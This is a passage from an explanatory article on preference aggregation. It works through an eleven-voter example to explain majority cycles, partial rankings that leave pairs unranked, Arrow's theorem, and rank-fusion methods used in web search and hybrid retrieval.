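# Combining individual preferences into a collective ranking, and letting the procedure abstain

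## Preferences, pairwise counts and what it means to leave a pair unranked

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective verdict. Elections aggregate ballots, search systems merge several lists of results, and companies that train language models combine the judgements of annotators who mark which of two answers they prefer. Economists and philosophers study these procedures in social choice theory, which dates back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in the 1780s and took its modern form with Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951.

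A collective ranking usually covers every pair of items, such as candidates, web pages or model answers, by placing one above the other or declaring them equal. Less has been written about procedures that may decline to do either. In *The importance of incompleteness*, the economist Amartya Sen (2018) argued for allowing incomplete preferences in social choice theory. In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) built rankings that leave pairs unranked where people disagree too much.

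### From ballots to pairwise counts

Take eleven voters and four items, A, B, C and D. Five voters rank them ABCD, best first. Four rank them BCAD, and two rank them CABD. This full list of everybody's preferences is the profile. For each pair of items, the pairwise count is the number of voters who prefer the first to the second, set against the number who prefer the reverse:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
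|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 4 |
| B and C | 9 | 2 |
| C and A | 6 | 5 |
| A, B or C against D | 11 | 0 |

D is everybody's last choice. Among the other three, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each of the eleven voters has a coherent order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through the smallest case, which Condorcet discovered, in which one voter holds each of the same three orders of A, B and C. There is no Condorcet winner here, meaning an item that beats every other item in the pairwise counts. The Smith set, which is the smallest group of items that each beat every item outside the group, consists of A, B and C. Any ranking of these three that leaves no pair unranked must contradict at least one of the majorities, and Arrow's theorem shows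 that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting but affects every procedure that meets a short list of plausible conditions.

Besides ranking all the items, people can express preferences by casting a single vote, rating items on a scale, or comparing two items at a time. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) adds the choice a user makes from a small set of items. Kadekodi and colleagues code votes, ratings and rankings in the same way. For each person and each pair of items, the code is 1 if the person strictly prefers the first item, −1 if they strictly prefer the second, and 0 if they are indifferent. The pairwise counts are the number of people coded 1 and the number coded −1 for each pair.

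How much information a ballot loses when it is converted to pairwise preferences depends on its format. A ranking loses nothing, since the order of four items can be rebuilt from its six pairwise preferences. Ratings lose the distances between items, so a voter who gives A five points and B four is recorded the same way as one who gives A five and B one. A vote for a single favourite has little to lose because it contains little information to begin with. If the eleven voters had named only a favourite, A would have received five votes, B four and C two. A vote for B is converted to a preference for B over everything else and indifference among the rest, so A would lead C by 5 to 2, with the four BCAD voters counted as indifferent between the two. Those four in fact prefer C, and without their preferences the majority for C over A disappears, as does the cycle, though nobody's preferences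 have changed.

People have long disagreed about whether the lost distances matter. Arrow thought they did not, because he saw no meaningful way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. Ratings also have a calibration problem, since one person's three may be another's four, and Kadekodi and colleagues point out that the conversion can remove it. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, modelled paired comparisons with graded answers (much better, slightly better) and argued that binary answers can recover the true ranking more accurately. Their argument concerns recovering one underlying order from noisy answers, not the case where a minority cares a great deal and the majority hardly at all. Pairwise counts cannot detect that case.

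Asking a person to compare every pair directly takes 190 questions for twenty items. But it can reveal circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking form cannot record.

Adding up individual preferences into pairwise counts also loses information about how each voter ranked the items. If one voter ranks three items ABC and another ranks them CBA, they split 1 to 1 on every pair. So do two voters who rank them ACB and BCA. B is everyone's second choice in the first profile and C is in the second, but no procedure that uses only the counts can distinguish the two profiles.

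### Rankings with and without gaps

A total order compares every pair of items. Arrow used a version that allows ties, which economists call a weak ordering. A partial order may leave pairs uncompared, but it must be transitive, meaning that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.

A procedure abstains on a pair when it leaves that pair unranked. Suppose a procedure ranks a pair only when at least nine of the eleven voters agree on its order. It ranks B above C and ranks A, B and C above D, but leaves A unranked against both B and C. The result is a partial order, and its coverage, the share of pairs that are ranked, is four out of six.

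A tiered ranking is a more restricted kind of partial order. Kadekodi and colleagues define it as a division of the items into successive tiers, in which two items are comparable only if they lie in different tiers. The partial order above is not a tiered ranking. A is unranked against both B and C, so all three would have to share a tier, and the ranking could then no longer place B above C. The best tiered ranking under the nine-vote requirement puts A, B and C in the top tier and D below. Coverage falls to three out of six pairs, and the lost comparison, B above C, is one that nine of the eleven voters support. The advantage of tiers is simplicity, because a reader can quickly see which comparisons the ranking makes.

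### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

A tie and an unranked pair can look identical in a written ranking, with two names on the same line. A tie is a judgement that the two items are equally good, so anything better than one is also better than the other. When a pair is unranked, an item may be better than one of the two without being better than the other.

Adding an item to the election shows that A and B are unranked rather than tied. Suppose every voter places a new item, A+, just above A; if A is a building plan, A+ might be the same plan at a slightly lower cost. All eleven voters prefer A+ to A, but A+ has the same supporters against B as A does, so the voters still split 7 to 4. The nine-vote procedure therefore ranks A+ above A but leaves both unranked against B. If A and B were tied, A+ would have to rank above B, because it ranks above A.

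Even an exact split fails this test. Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. These voters also split 1 to 1 between A+ and B. If every even split were a tie, A+ and A would both be equal to B and therefore to each other, but A+ is better than A.

The reasoning comes from the philosophy of value, where it is called the small-improvement argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) trace the version for preferences to the 1950s and give Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. If the two original careers were equal, the improved legal career would have to be better.

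Some philosophers object to the argument by holding that the careers are comparable and the chooser merely lacks the knowledge to compare them. Others attribute the difficulty to the vagueness of "better than", and *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related objection that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Ruth Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but thinks the items stand in a fourth, which she calls being on a par.

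Most of this does not affect the election example. Its premises are vote counts and a published requirement of nine votes, so it doesn't rely on an intuition about careers. But those premises support only a modest conclusion about what it means when the procedure leaves a pair unranked. A procedure with a lower requirement would have ranked A above B.

The literature does not consistently use different words for equivalent and incomparable items. Kadekodi and colleagues note that items sharing a place in a bucket order, an older kind of grouped ranking, count as equivalent, whereas items sharing a tier are incomparable. In *Learning when to rank*, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) group competitors whenever match results give too little evidence to separate them, and they call the result a ranking with ties. The word is accurate within their model, where competitors of the same rank have the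 same strength. But too little evidence of a difference is a poor reason to conclude that competitors are equal, so the ties are best read as a simplifying assumption of the model.

### Non-voters, missing answers and indifferent voters

Several other things are called abstention, or resemble it, but differ from a procedure's decision to leave a pair unranked. The most familiar is a voter's choice not to vote. If the two CABD voters don't vote, A beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 0, and A beats C by 5 to 4, which removes the cycle and makes A a Condorcet winner. Non-voters can thus make the collective verdict more decisive, whereas leaving a pair unranked makes it less decisive.

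Missing data is a different case, in which a person takes part but never states a preference on some pair. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) treats the common case in which each voter ranks only some of the items. A voter may also have considered both items and found them equally good. *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021) uses "abstain" for voters of roughly this sort, those whose own ballot is equally close to two proposed collective rankings, and it distinguishes a majority of all voters from a majority of those who do not abstain. If the two CABD voters were indifferent between A and B, for example, A would have five supporters against four, which is a majority of the voters with a preference but one short of a majority of all eleven.

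Somebody therefore has to decide how to count indifferent voters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares three conventions on data from Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers of two language models side by side: drop the ties, give each side half a vote, or count every tie against the first model. With two indifferent voters in the example, A's share against B is 56 per cent under the first convention, 55 under the second and 45 under the third, so the third reverses the majority.

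The meaning of these individual ties is not obvious. In the Chatbot Arena data, they are more common when the two models are close. Among pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less, the median tie rate was 21.1 per cent. This is consistent with reading a tie as a sign that the models are equal. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found on three datasets that ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later outcomes by 1 to 3 per cent, although ties made up 30 to 40 per cent of the contests. Both findings can be true, because a single tie may depend more on the question, which perhaps any model could answer, than on the models, while the rate of ties over hundreds of contests still reflects how close the models are.

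Kadekodi and colleagues code missing and indifferent preferences alike as 0, and their method treats each 0 as a possible objection to either ordering. If the two CABD voters had not compared A with B, the method would count up to six objectors to placing A above B: the four known objectors and the two voters who gave no answer. The method is deliberately cautious, to protect every published comparison against whatever the missing answers turn out to be. But a pair left unranked for this reason no longer shows whether people lacked a preference or nobody asked them.

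### Gaps that more information could fill

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes tentative from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when a pair is not yet ranked but further information or reflection could settle it. Assertive incompleteness is the claim that the pair cannot be ranked, even after all inquiry is done.

The two kinds of gap correspond roughly to two reasons a procedure may have for abstaining, which are too little data, the concern of Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, and real disagreement, the concern of Kadekodi and colleagues. Either reason can apply to the same count. Suppose the eleven voters are a random sample from a large population that is evenly divided between A and B. About 55 per cent of such samples would show a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 4, in one direction or the other. The count is therefore almost no evidence that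 the population prefers A, and a gap between A and B is tentative because more ballots could close it. If the eleven are instead the whole electorate, there are no more voters to sample, and a procedure that leaves A and B unranked because four voters prefer B leaves an assertive gap.

Increasing the number of voters in the same proportions separates the reasons for abstaining. If 1,100 sampled voters split 700 to 400, chance is no longer a credible explanation of A's lead. A procedure that abstained because it had too little data should now rank the pair, but one that abstained because 36 per cent of the voters disagreed has as much reason to abstain as before.

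The correspondence is only rough because people can change their minds. Sen's tentative gaps include those that reflection might close, and argument may still resolve a disagreement that no number of extra ballots would. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating the lack of a single winner as a signal to deliberate further, which would make no sense if every gap due to disagreement were permanent.

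## How voting rules force a full ranking

Most voting rules return a full ranking even when the majorities form a cycle, but they override different voters' preferences to do so. The rules named after Jean-Charles de Borda, Arthur Copeland and John Kemeny return three different results from the eleven ballots.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Borda's rule awards points by position and ranks the items by their totals. With four items, a ballot gives three points to its top item, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. A comes first on five ballots, second on two and third on four, so it collects 15 + 4 + 4 = 23 points. B collects 24, C 19 and D none, so the ranking is BACD. The pairwise counts yield the same totals, because an item's points on a ballot equal the number of items below it. A ranks above B on 7 ballots, above C on 5 and above D on 11, which again makes 23.

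Copeland's rule gives an item one point for every item it beats head-to-head and half a point for every even split. The size of the majority makes no difference, so B's 9–2 win over C counts for as much as C's 6–5 win over A. A beats B and D, B beats C and D, and C beats A and D, so A, B and C have two points each and D has none. The ranking is complete only because it treats A, B and C as equally good, which none of the eleven voters believes.

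Kemeny's rule compares whole rankings. For each possible total order, it counts the pairwise preferences that the order overrules, adding one for every voter and every pair on which that voter disagrees with the order. It returns the order with the lowest count. Any order that does not put D last overrules at least eleven extra preferences, which leaves six contenders:

| Order | Overruled preferences |
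|---|---|
| ABCD | 12 |
| BCAD | 14 |
| BACD (Borda's result) | 15 |
| CABD | 18 |
| ACBD | 19 |
| CBAD | 21 |

The ranking ABCD overrules 12 preferences: four voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and six prefer C to A. The six who prefer C to A are a majority, though the smallest of the three majorities in the cycle.

Kemeny's rule is hard to compute. Four items have 24 possible orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion. Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every set of votes. With many items, people often settle for the best order a program finds in the time available.

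### What the majorities settle

All three rules put D last. Unanimity alone requires this here, but the more general extended Condorcet criterion also covers cases where voters are not unanimous. If the items divide into two groups and every item in one group beats every item in the other, the criterion requires the ranking to place the whole winning group first. When the winning group has a single member, that member is the Condorcet winner.

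The only such division here is between A, B and C on one side and D on the other, so the criterion fixes three of the six pairs. The order within the cycle comes from the voting rule, and a different rule can produce a different order without contradicting the majorities where they are consistent.

Copeland's rule always meets the criterion. Each item in the winning group beats every item outside it, while an outside item can at most beat all the other outside items, so it scores at least one point less. Kemeny's rule also meets the criterion. If an order placed an outside item directly above a member of the winning group, swapping the two would match the majority's preference and leave every other pair unchanged, so the original order could not have had the lowest count.

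Borda's rule can violate the Condorcet criterion. If the two CABD voters do not vote, A becomes the Condorcet winner, but Borda's rule still puts B first, by 22 points to 19. This happens because the four BCAD voters place A two positions below B, while the five ABCD voters place B only one position below A.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow did not study particular rules. He listed conditions that a procedure might have to meet, and asked which procedures meet all of them. In their modern form, the conditions are:

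- Unrestricted domain: the procedure returns a result for every possible profile.
- Collective ordering: the result is complete, meaning that it ranks one item above the other or declares a tie for every pair, and it is transitive.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one item to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective verdict on two items depends only on how individuals rank those two. If every voter's preference between X and Y is the same in two profiles, the verdict on X and Y must be the same as well.
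- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other voters prefer.

Arrow proved that with at least three items and two voters, no procedure meets all these conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets every one except transitivity. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny always return an ordering but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) gives a proof that makes the link to majority cycles explicit. The version here rearranges that argument and shows that any procedure meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator.

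The argument begins by ruling out ties between items on which every voter has a strict preference. Suppose some voters prefer X to Y, the rest prefer Y to X, and the procedure ranks X and Y as tied. Let X's supporters rank the items XYZ and the others YZX. Everyone prefers Y to Z, so unanimity puts Y above Z, and transitivity then puts X above Z. Now let X's supporters rank them XZY and the others ZYX. Everyone prefers Z to Y, so by the same reasoning Z must be above X. But no voter's preference between X and Z has changed, so IIA requires the same ranking of X and Z in both cases. The tie is therefore impossible, and a complete procedure must place either X or Y above the other. A procedure that may leave X and Y unranked avoids this contradiction. If X is unranked against Y and Y is above Z, it does not follow that X is above Z, so the procedure can leave X and Z unranked in both profiles.

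A group prevails on X over Y if the procedure ranks X above Y whenever all members prefer X and everyone else prefers Y. A group that prevails on one pair prevails on every pair. Suppose a group prevails on X over Y, its members rank the items XYZ, and everyone else ranks them YZX. The procedure ranks X above Y because the group prevails on that pair, and Y above Z because everyone prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it ranks X above Z, although only the group prefers X to Z. By IIA, the group therefore prevails on X over Z. Similar profiles extend this to every other pair.

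The whole electorate prevails, by unanimity, so some group prevails while no smaller part of it does. Suppose this group has at least two members, and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank the items XYZ, the second ZXY, and everyone outside the group YZX. The eleven voters rank A, B and C in these same orders. The whole group prefers X to Y, so X is above Y. Only the second part prefers Z to Y, and it cannot prevail alone, so Z is not above Y. The proof uses completeness again here. The procedure must rank the pair and cannot declare a tie, so Y is above Z. In the same way, only the first part prefers X to Z, so Z is above X. The result is a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

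The group must therefore have just one member, and this voter is a dictator. Suppose the voter ranks X above Z and Z above Y, while everyone else puts Z first and ranks X and Y in any way. The collective ranking puts X above Z because the voter prevails on that pair even when everyone else disagrees, and it puts Z above Y by unanimity. It therefore puts X above Y, whatever the others think of the two.

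Completeness thus forces the procedure to rank Y above Z if it does not rank Z above Y. Without completeness, the procedure could leave the pair unranked and the proof could not continue, though other theorems limit what procedures that leave pairs unranked can achieve. Livson and Prokopenko also prove a stronger result: if a procedure returns a verdict or a tie on every pair and meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some profile produces a cycle through every item. Such a cycle leaves no item in a definite place, whereas the cycle among A, B and C still leaves D last. The theorem does not establish how often such profiles occur.

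Arrow first argued that a collective verdict should be an ordering because rational choice requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applies a standard for individuals to groups, and Arrow later gave a different reason, that a group's choice should not depend on the path it takes. In the example, majority voting violates this condition because the winner depends on which pair the voters compare first. If they start with A and B, then compare the winner with C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with C and A, B wins.

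This is a good reason to want transitivity, but it does little to support completeness. The partial order that requires nine votes ranks B above C and leaves A unranked against both. If an item is eliminated only when the order ranks another item above it, A and B remain whichever pair the voters consider first.

### How a third item changes the verdict

Borda's rule puts B above A, although seven of the eleven voters prefer A. Each of those seven gives A a one-point lead over B. The other four rank C between B and A, so each gives B a two-point lead. If C is removed from every ballot, each voter's preference between A and B counts equally, and A leads B by 18 points to 15.

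Strictly speaking, IIA concerns a change in preferences while the list of items stays the same. The example violates this version too. If the four BCAD voters switched to BACD, A would overtake B by 27 points to 24, even though no voter changed how they rank A against B.

The other two rules have the same weakness. Kemeny's rule ranks A above C, but if B is removed, it ranks C above A, by 6 votes to 5. Copeland's ranking of B and C changes if we add A+, the slightly improved version of A that every voter places just above A. A+ and C then earn three points each, and A and B earn two each. C was tied with B but now ranks above it, even though nine of the eleven voters prefer B to C.

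In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in rankings of language models. They used results from HELM MMLU, which tests models on 57 academic and professional subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as voters. When they ranked fifteen models on high-school world history by average position, which is equivalent to Borda's rule, Claude-3-Opus placed above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen, reversed that order. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

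It is debatable whether every reversal is a fault. Gerry Mackie argued that the word "irrelevant" is misleading, using the 2000 American presidential election as an example. Preferences about Abraham Lincoln have no bearing on whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but IIA also excludes their preferences about Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A supporter of Borda's rule can similarly say that the four BCAD voters revealed something by placing C between B and A, but it is less clear what. They may dislike A strongly, or they may find C and A almost equally good.

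A more practical argument for IIA is that rules which violate it invite strategic voting. If two of the five ABCD voters submit ACBD instead, Borda's totals become 23 for A, 22 for B and 21 for C, so A, their favourite, wins. The strategy is risky because C wins with 24 if all five do it. Borda reportedly responded to this objection by saying that he intended his method for honest people.

### When preferences share a structure

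Arrow's theorem requires a procedure to handle every possible profile, but some profiles may never arise. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting returns a transitive ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the items can be arranged on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. One wants it hot, one cold, and the third likes it warm but would rather have it hot than cold. Warm porridge, the median bear's favourite, beats both alternatives.

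The eleven ballots do not fit any such line. When three items lie on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last among them, but A, B and C each come last of the three on some ballot. A broader condition, introduced by Sen in 1966, requires that for any three items, the voters agree that some particular one is not the best, or not the worst, or not in the middle. The example fails this too, because A, B and C each appear in all three positions across the ballots.

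Black requires an odd number of voters because an even number can split evenly. The two voters who split 1 to 1 on A versus B and on A+ versus B have single-peaked preferences along the line B, A+, A. But majority voting gives a transitive result for them only if it leaves those two pairs unranked instead of declaring ties.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often this kind of structure occurs on HELM MMLU. Preferences were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 41 per cent of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Majority voting gave a transitive ranking in about 94 per cent of individual profiles, compared with 67 per cent of random ones. But most of the measures were variants of accuracy, so they agreed almost by construction. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, 40 per cent of profiles were single-peaked, and majority voting was transitive in 81 per cent. Many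 of the combinations also contained only three to five models, and the structure became rarer as models were added.

Results were less orderly on OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 of 80 datasets met one of the structural conditions that Gordienko and colleagues tested, though 40 produced a transitive majority ranking. Another 21 had a Condorcet winner. For the remaining 19, the researchers recommend reporting the Smith set as a shortlist and choosing from it according to the needs of the application. The Smith set was smaller than the full list of models in 18 of these datasets.

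### Newer ways to break a cycle

If a cycle occurs and the rule must name a winner, it can override the weakest majority. Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, takes the majorities from largest margin to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts the three unanimous victories over D, then B over C by seven votes, then A over B by three. It rejects C over A, which has a margin of one, and returns ABCD, the same order as Kemeny's rule.

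*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) proposes a simpler variant of Ranked Pairs that also rejects any majority against an item that has already lost an accepted comparison. River therefore accepts only one defeat for each item except the winner. In the example, it accepts three majorities where Ranked Pairs accepts five, and it also elects A. The accepted majorities form a tree with a single path from the winner to each other item, which makes complaints easy to answer. If the six voters who prefer C to A object to A's victory, the reply is that A beats B and B beats C, both by larger margins. The tree justifies the winner but does not fully rank the losers.

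River's main advantage is its resistance to manipulation by adding inferior items. Suppose A's supporters nominate a copy of A that every voter ranks just below the original. Under Borda's rule, this changes the winner, and A now leads B by 34 points to 28. Döring and colleagues prove that adding an item which everyone ranks below some existing item never changes River's winner, given a suitable method for breaking ties between equal margins. They also prove, with counterexamples of at most five items, that Ranked Pairs and three related rules lack this protection. Their proofs and constructed profiles do not show how often the difference would matter in real elections.

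### Choosing a rule by its consistency

A group with many defensible rules to choose from could pick the one whose results depend least on who happened to vote. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* develops this idea into a method that splits the voters at random into two halves, applies each rule to both halves and counts the pairs of alternatives that are ordered differently in the two rankings. The method repeats this over many splits and selects the rule with the fewest such pairs on average.

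The researchers first tested the rules on artificial data, generated by adding noise to a known true ranking. The most consistent rule also came closest to the true ranking, but which rule this was depended on the type of noise. They then turned to 25 American municipal elections held under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. In 21 of them, at least one rule showed no disagreement between the halves, though not always the same one. In some elections, instant-runoff voting was the least consistent rule they tested.

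Borda's rule was among the most consistent on reviewers' rankings of more than 1,600 telescope proposals, and Kemeny's rule did notably worse. This may be weak evidence against Kemeny's rule itself, because the researchers stopped the search for its ranking after 15 minutes per split and used the best order found by then.

Choosing a rule in this way can penalise an item for gaining support, even if none of the candidate rules would. Moving the item up on some ballots can cause the method to select a different rule, under which the item does worse. However, if every candidate rule respects unanimity or always elects a Condorcet winner, the combined procedure does so too.

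A rule can also be consistent when many voters disagree with its ranking. If 1,100 voters split 700 to 400 in favour of A over B, nearly every random half of them will favour A too. A rule that ranks A above B will therefore look almost perfectly consistent, although 400 voters disagree with it.

The measure is also designed to discourage ties. A rule that declared every item equal would give the same ranking for both halves of the voters, so the researchers count a pair as half a disagreement if either half produces a tie. Ordering the pair by coin toss would add the same amount on average. A rule therefore scores better by ranking any pair whose order is even slightly more consistent between the halves than a coin toss, however evenly the voters are divided.

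## How search systems merge rankings

A metasearch engine sends a query to several search engines and merges their results into one list. The search engines are the voters, and the documents are the items they rank. Hybrid retrieval merges rankings within a single system, usually with two voters. One is a keyword method, most often BM25, which scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. The other is a dense retriever, which uses a neural network to turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's.

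Merging search results differs from holding an election. A results page has to show documents in some order, however much the lists disagree. The result can also be checked independently, because people can judge whether the top documents answer the query. And because a search engine has no interests that a merged ranking could harm, a method may overrule any engine's ranking if this brings better documents to the top.

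### Lists that leave most documents out

Search engines return only their first few hundred results, and no engine covers the whole web. When a page is missing from an engine's list, the merging system often cannot determine whether the engine ranked it below the cutoff, which counts against the page, or never indexed it, which is unrelated to its quality.

In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) collected the top 100 results from seven search engines for each of 38 queries. On average, the seven lists for a query contained about 423 different pages, of which about 284 appeared on only one list and fewer than two appeared on all seven. Seven lists of 100 contain at most 34,650 different pairs of pages, but 423 pages form about 89,000 pairs. At least three-fifths of the pairs therefore didn't appear together on any list, yet the merged ranking ordered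 every pair.

### MC4 and local Kemenization

Dwork and colleagues regarded Kemeny's rule as the ideal way to merge the lists, but they proved that computing it is NP-hard with as few as four lists. They proposed faster methods, several of which use a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. In the most successful method, MC4, each step picks a page at random from all the pages on the lists. The walk moves to that page if a majority of the lists containing both pages rank it above the current one, and otherwise stays put. MC4 then ranks the pages by the share of time the walk spends on each in the long run.

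This resembles Copeland's rule, since a page ranks high by winning many majority comparisons, but beating a strong page increases the time the walk spends on the winner more than beating a weak one does. The walk can also connect two pages that no list compares, by passing through other pages.

In the eleven-voter election, the walk can go from A only to C, from C only to B, and from B only to A. If it starts at D, it eventually leaves and never returns. Each move among A, B and C has a probability of one in four per step, so in the long run the walk spends a third of its time on each of them. MC4 therefore ties A, B and C and puts D last, as Copeland's rule does, and a results page would need another way to choose which of the three to show first.

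The Markov chains do not guarantee the extended Condorcet criterion, so Dwork and colleagues added a second step, local Kemenization, which can repair the output of any method. It works down an initial ranking from the top, adding each item to the bottom of a new list. The added item then moves up one place at a time, as long as a majority prefers it to the item directly above. In the finished list, no swap of two neighbours would reduce the number of overruled preferences, which is enough to meet the criterion.

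Starting from Borda's ranking BACD, local Kemenization places B, then adds A, which moves above B by 7 votes to 4. C stays below B, and D stays last. The result, ABCD, is also Kemeny's ranking. If the initial ranking is CABD or BCAD, however, nothing moves, although CABD overrules 18 preferences and ABCD only 12. The procedure puts D last from any starting point, but the order of A, B and C, which form a cycle, depends on the initial ranking.

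The result can be far worse than Kemeny's when lists are partial. Suppose one list ranks X above Y, another ranks Y above Z, and a hundred rank Z above X. The order XYZ contradicts all hundred, while YZX contradicts only one list. The procedure still leaves XYZ unchanged, because swapping either pair of neighbours would contradict one more list.

Dwork and colleagues tested the methods on their 38 queries by measuring how far each merged ranking departed from the engines' own lists. One measure was the share of page pairs on a list that the merged ranking reversed. Another, the scaled footrule, was the gap between a page's relative positions on the list and in the merged ranking.

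| Method | Pairs reversed | Pairs reversed after local Kemenization | Scaled footrule after local Kemenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 22.1% | 21.4% | 0.438 |
| Scaled footrule aggregation | 11.2% | 11.1% | 0.137 |
| MC4 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 0.181 |

Three other Markov chains fell between MC4 and Borda's rule. Scaled footrule aggregation did better than MC4 on the scaled footrule, the quantity it minimises, although Dwork and colleagues concluded that MC4 outperformed every other method. Borda's rule does poorly here because it must give points to pages that a list leaves out, and every way of doing so gives bad results on some sets of lists. Local Kemenization improved the results slightly, but it takes little computation and never increases the number of reversed pairs.

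None of these figures measures whether people found the results useful. If each engine's list were a copy of one correct order with random errors, a ranking close to all the lists would probably be close to the correct order too. That assumption fails when engines share a mistake, and a merged ranking that repeats the mistake still scores well.

### Pushing down spam

The main purpose of local Kemenization was to resist spam. Dwork and colleagues say that a page has spammed a search engine if the engine ranks it higher than a typical user thinks it deserves. They assume that for any two pages, most of the engines that compare them put them in the same order as most human evaluators would. A page that has spammed fewer than half of the engines then loses to every good page in the pairwise counts, so any ranking that meets the extended Condorcet criterion must place it below those pages. No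 way of combining the lists can help if a page has spammed most of the engines.

The argument is weaker when the lists barely overlap. Suppose one engine ranks a spam page first and no other engine returns it. MC4 compares two pages using only the lists that contain both, so no page beats the spam page, and a walk that reaches it never leaves. Treating a missing page as ranked below the cutoff would fix this, because any page on two other lists would then beat the spam page. But it would also penalise good pages that most engines have not yet indexed.

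Dwork and colleagues call their evidence on spam anecdotal. It consists of nine pages, found with three queries, that they judged to be spam. At least two engines had ranked each page too highly. One page ranked 4th, 41st and 43rd on three engines and fell to 63rd under MC4 with local Kemenization. Another fell from 1st on one engine to 93rd in the merged list. The merged lists were much longer than the engines' lists of 100, so many ordinary pages would have fallen as well.

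Protecting against page authors is also different from protecting against a dishonest voter, such as a search engine that promotes its owner's pages. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, consider a voter who wants the collective ranking to reverse as few of its own pairwise preferences as possible. They prove that no procedure can treat all voters equally, respect unanimity and ensure that such a voter never gains by misreporting its ranking if there are at least five items and an even number of voters. The same holds for four items when the number of voters is a multiple of four. The theorem covers procedures that must return a complete ranking without ties.

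### Condorcet-fuse and arbitrary order within cycles

Montague and Aslam (2002), in *Condorcet Fusion for Improved Retrieval*, accept cycles as a feature of the data. Their method starts from the majority graph, which has an arrow from each document to every document that it beats or ties. Documents that can be reached from one another by following arrows form a group, and the groups always have a clear order. Montague and Aslam treat the documents within a group as tied and consider their order of secondary importance.

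Building the whole graph takes too long for large collections, so Condorcet-fuse sorts the documents directly, deciding each comparison by majority vote among the lists. Montague and Aslam prove that the sorted list has the groups in the right order. Within a group, the order depends on which comparisons the sorting program makes.

Quicksort, for example, picks a document at random, places the documents that beat it above and the rest below, and then sorts each part in the same way. In the election, it returns CABD if it picks A first, ABCD if it picks B, and BCAD if it picks C. If it picks D first, the next pick determines the order. The three orders are equally likely, so the same ballots can produce any of three winners.

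Montague and Aslam say that standard test collections tend to produce large cyclic groups, so these groups may contain much of the list. They add that quicksort usually places a document high in its group if few others in the group beat it, so the order is not entirely random. But an even split also creates arrows in both directions. When a hybrid system merges lists from two retrievers, every disagreement is an even split, so majority voting cannot decide which document in the pair should rank higher.

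Montague and Aslam tested Condorcet-fuse on systems that research groups had submitted to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which supplies queries together with human judgements of relevance. They merged random sets of two to twelve systems from four collections, with up to 200 sets for each of 22 combinations of collection and set size. They scored the results by mean average precision, which rises as relevant documents move towards the top. Condorcet-fuse beat a Borda method they had introduced in *Models for Metasearch* in all 22 combinations. It beat the best single system in 19, but only 12 of those differences were statistically significant.

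Results worsened when some voters were near-copies of each other. In one TREC collection, the best system had a precision of 0.352. The next three, all from the same company, had between 0.266 and 0.280 and returned nearly the same documents. As soon as two of these three joined the merger, they outvoted the best system on every pair of documents where they agreed, and performance dropped until six systems took part. Removing one of any two systems with very similar results largely fixed the problem.

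### Reciprocal rank fusion

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, returned to awarding points by position. A document's score is the sum, over all lists, of 1/(*k* + *r*), where *r* is its position on the list and *k* is a constant they set to 60. First place is therefore worth 1/61 and second place 1/62.

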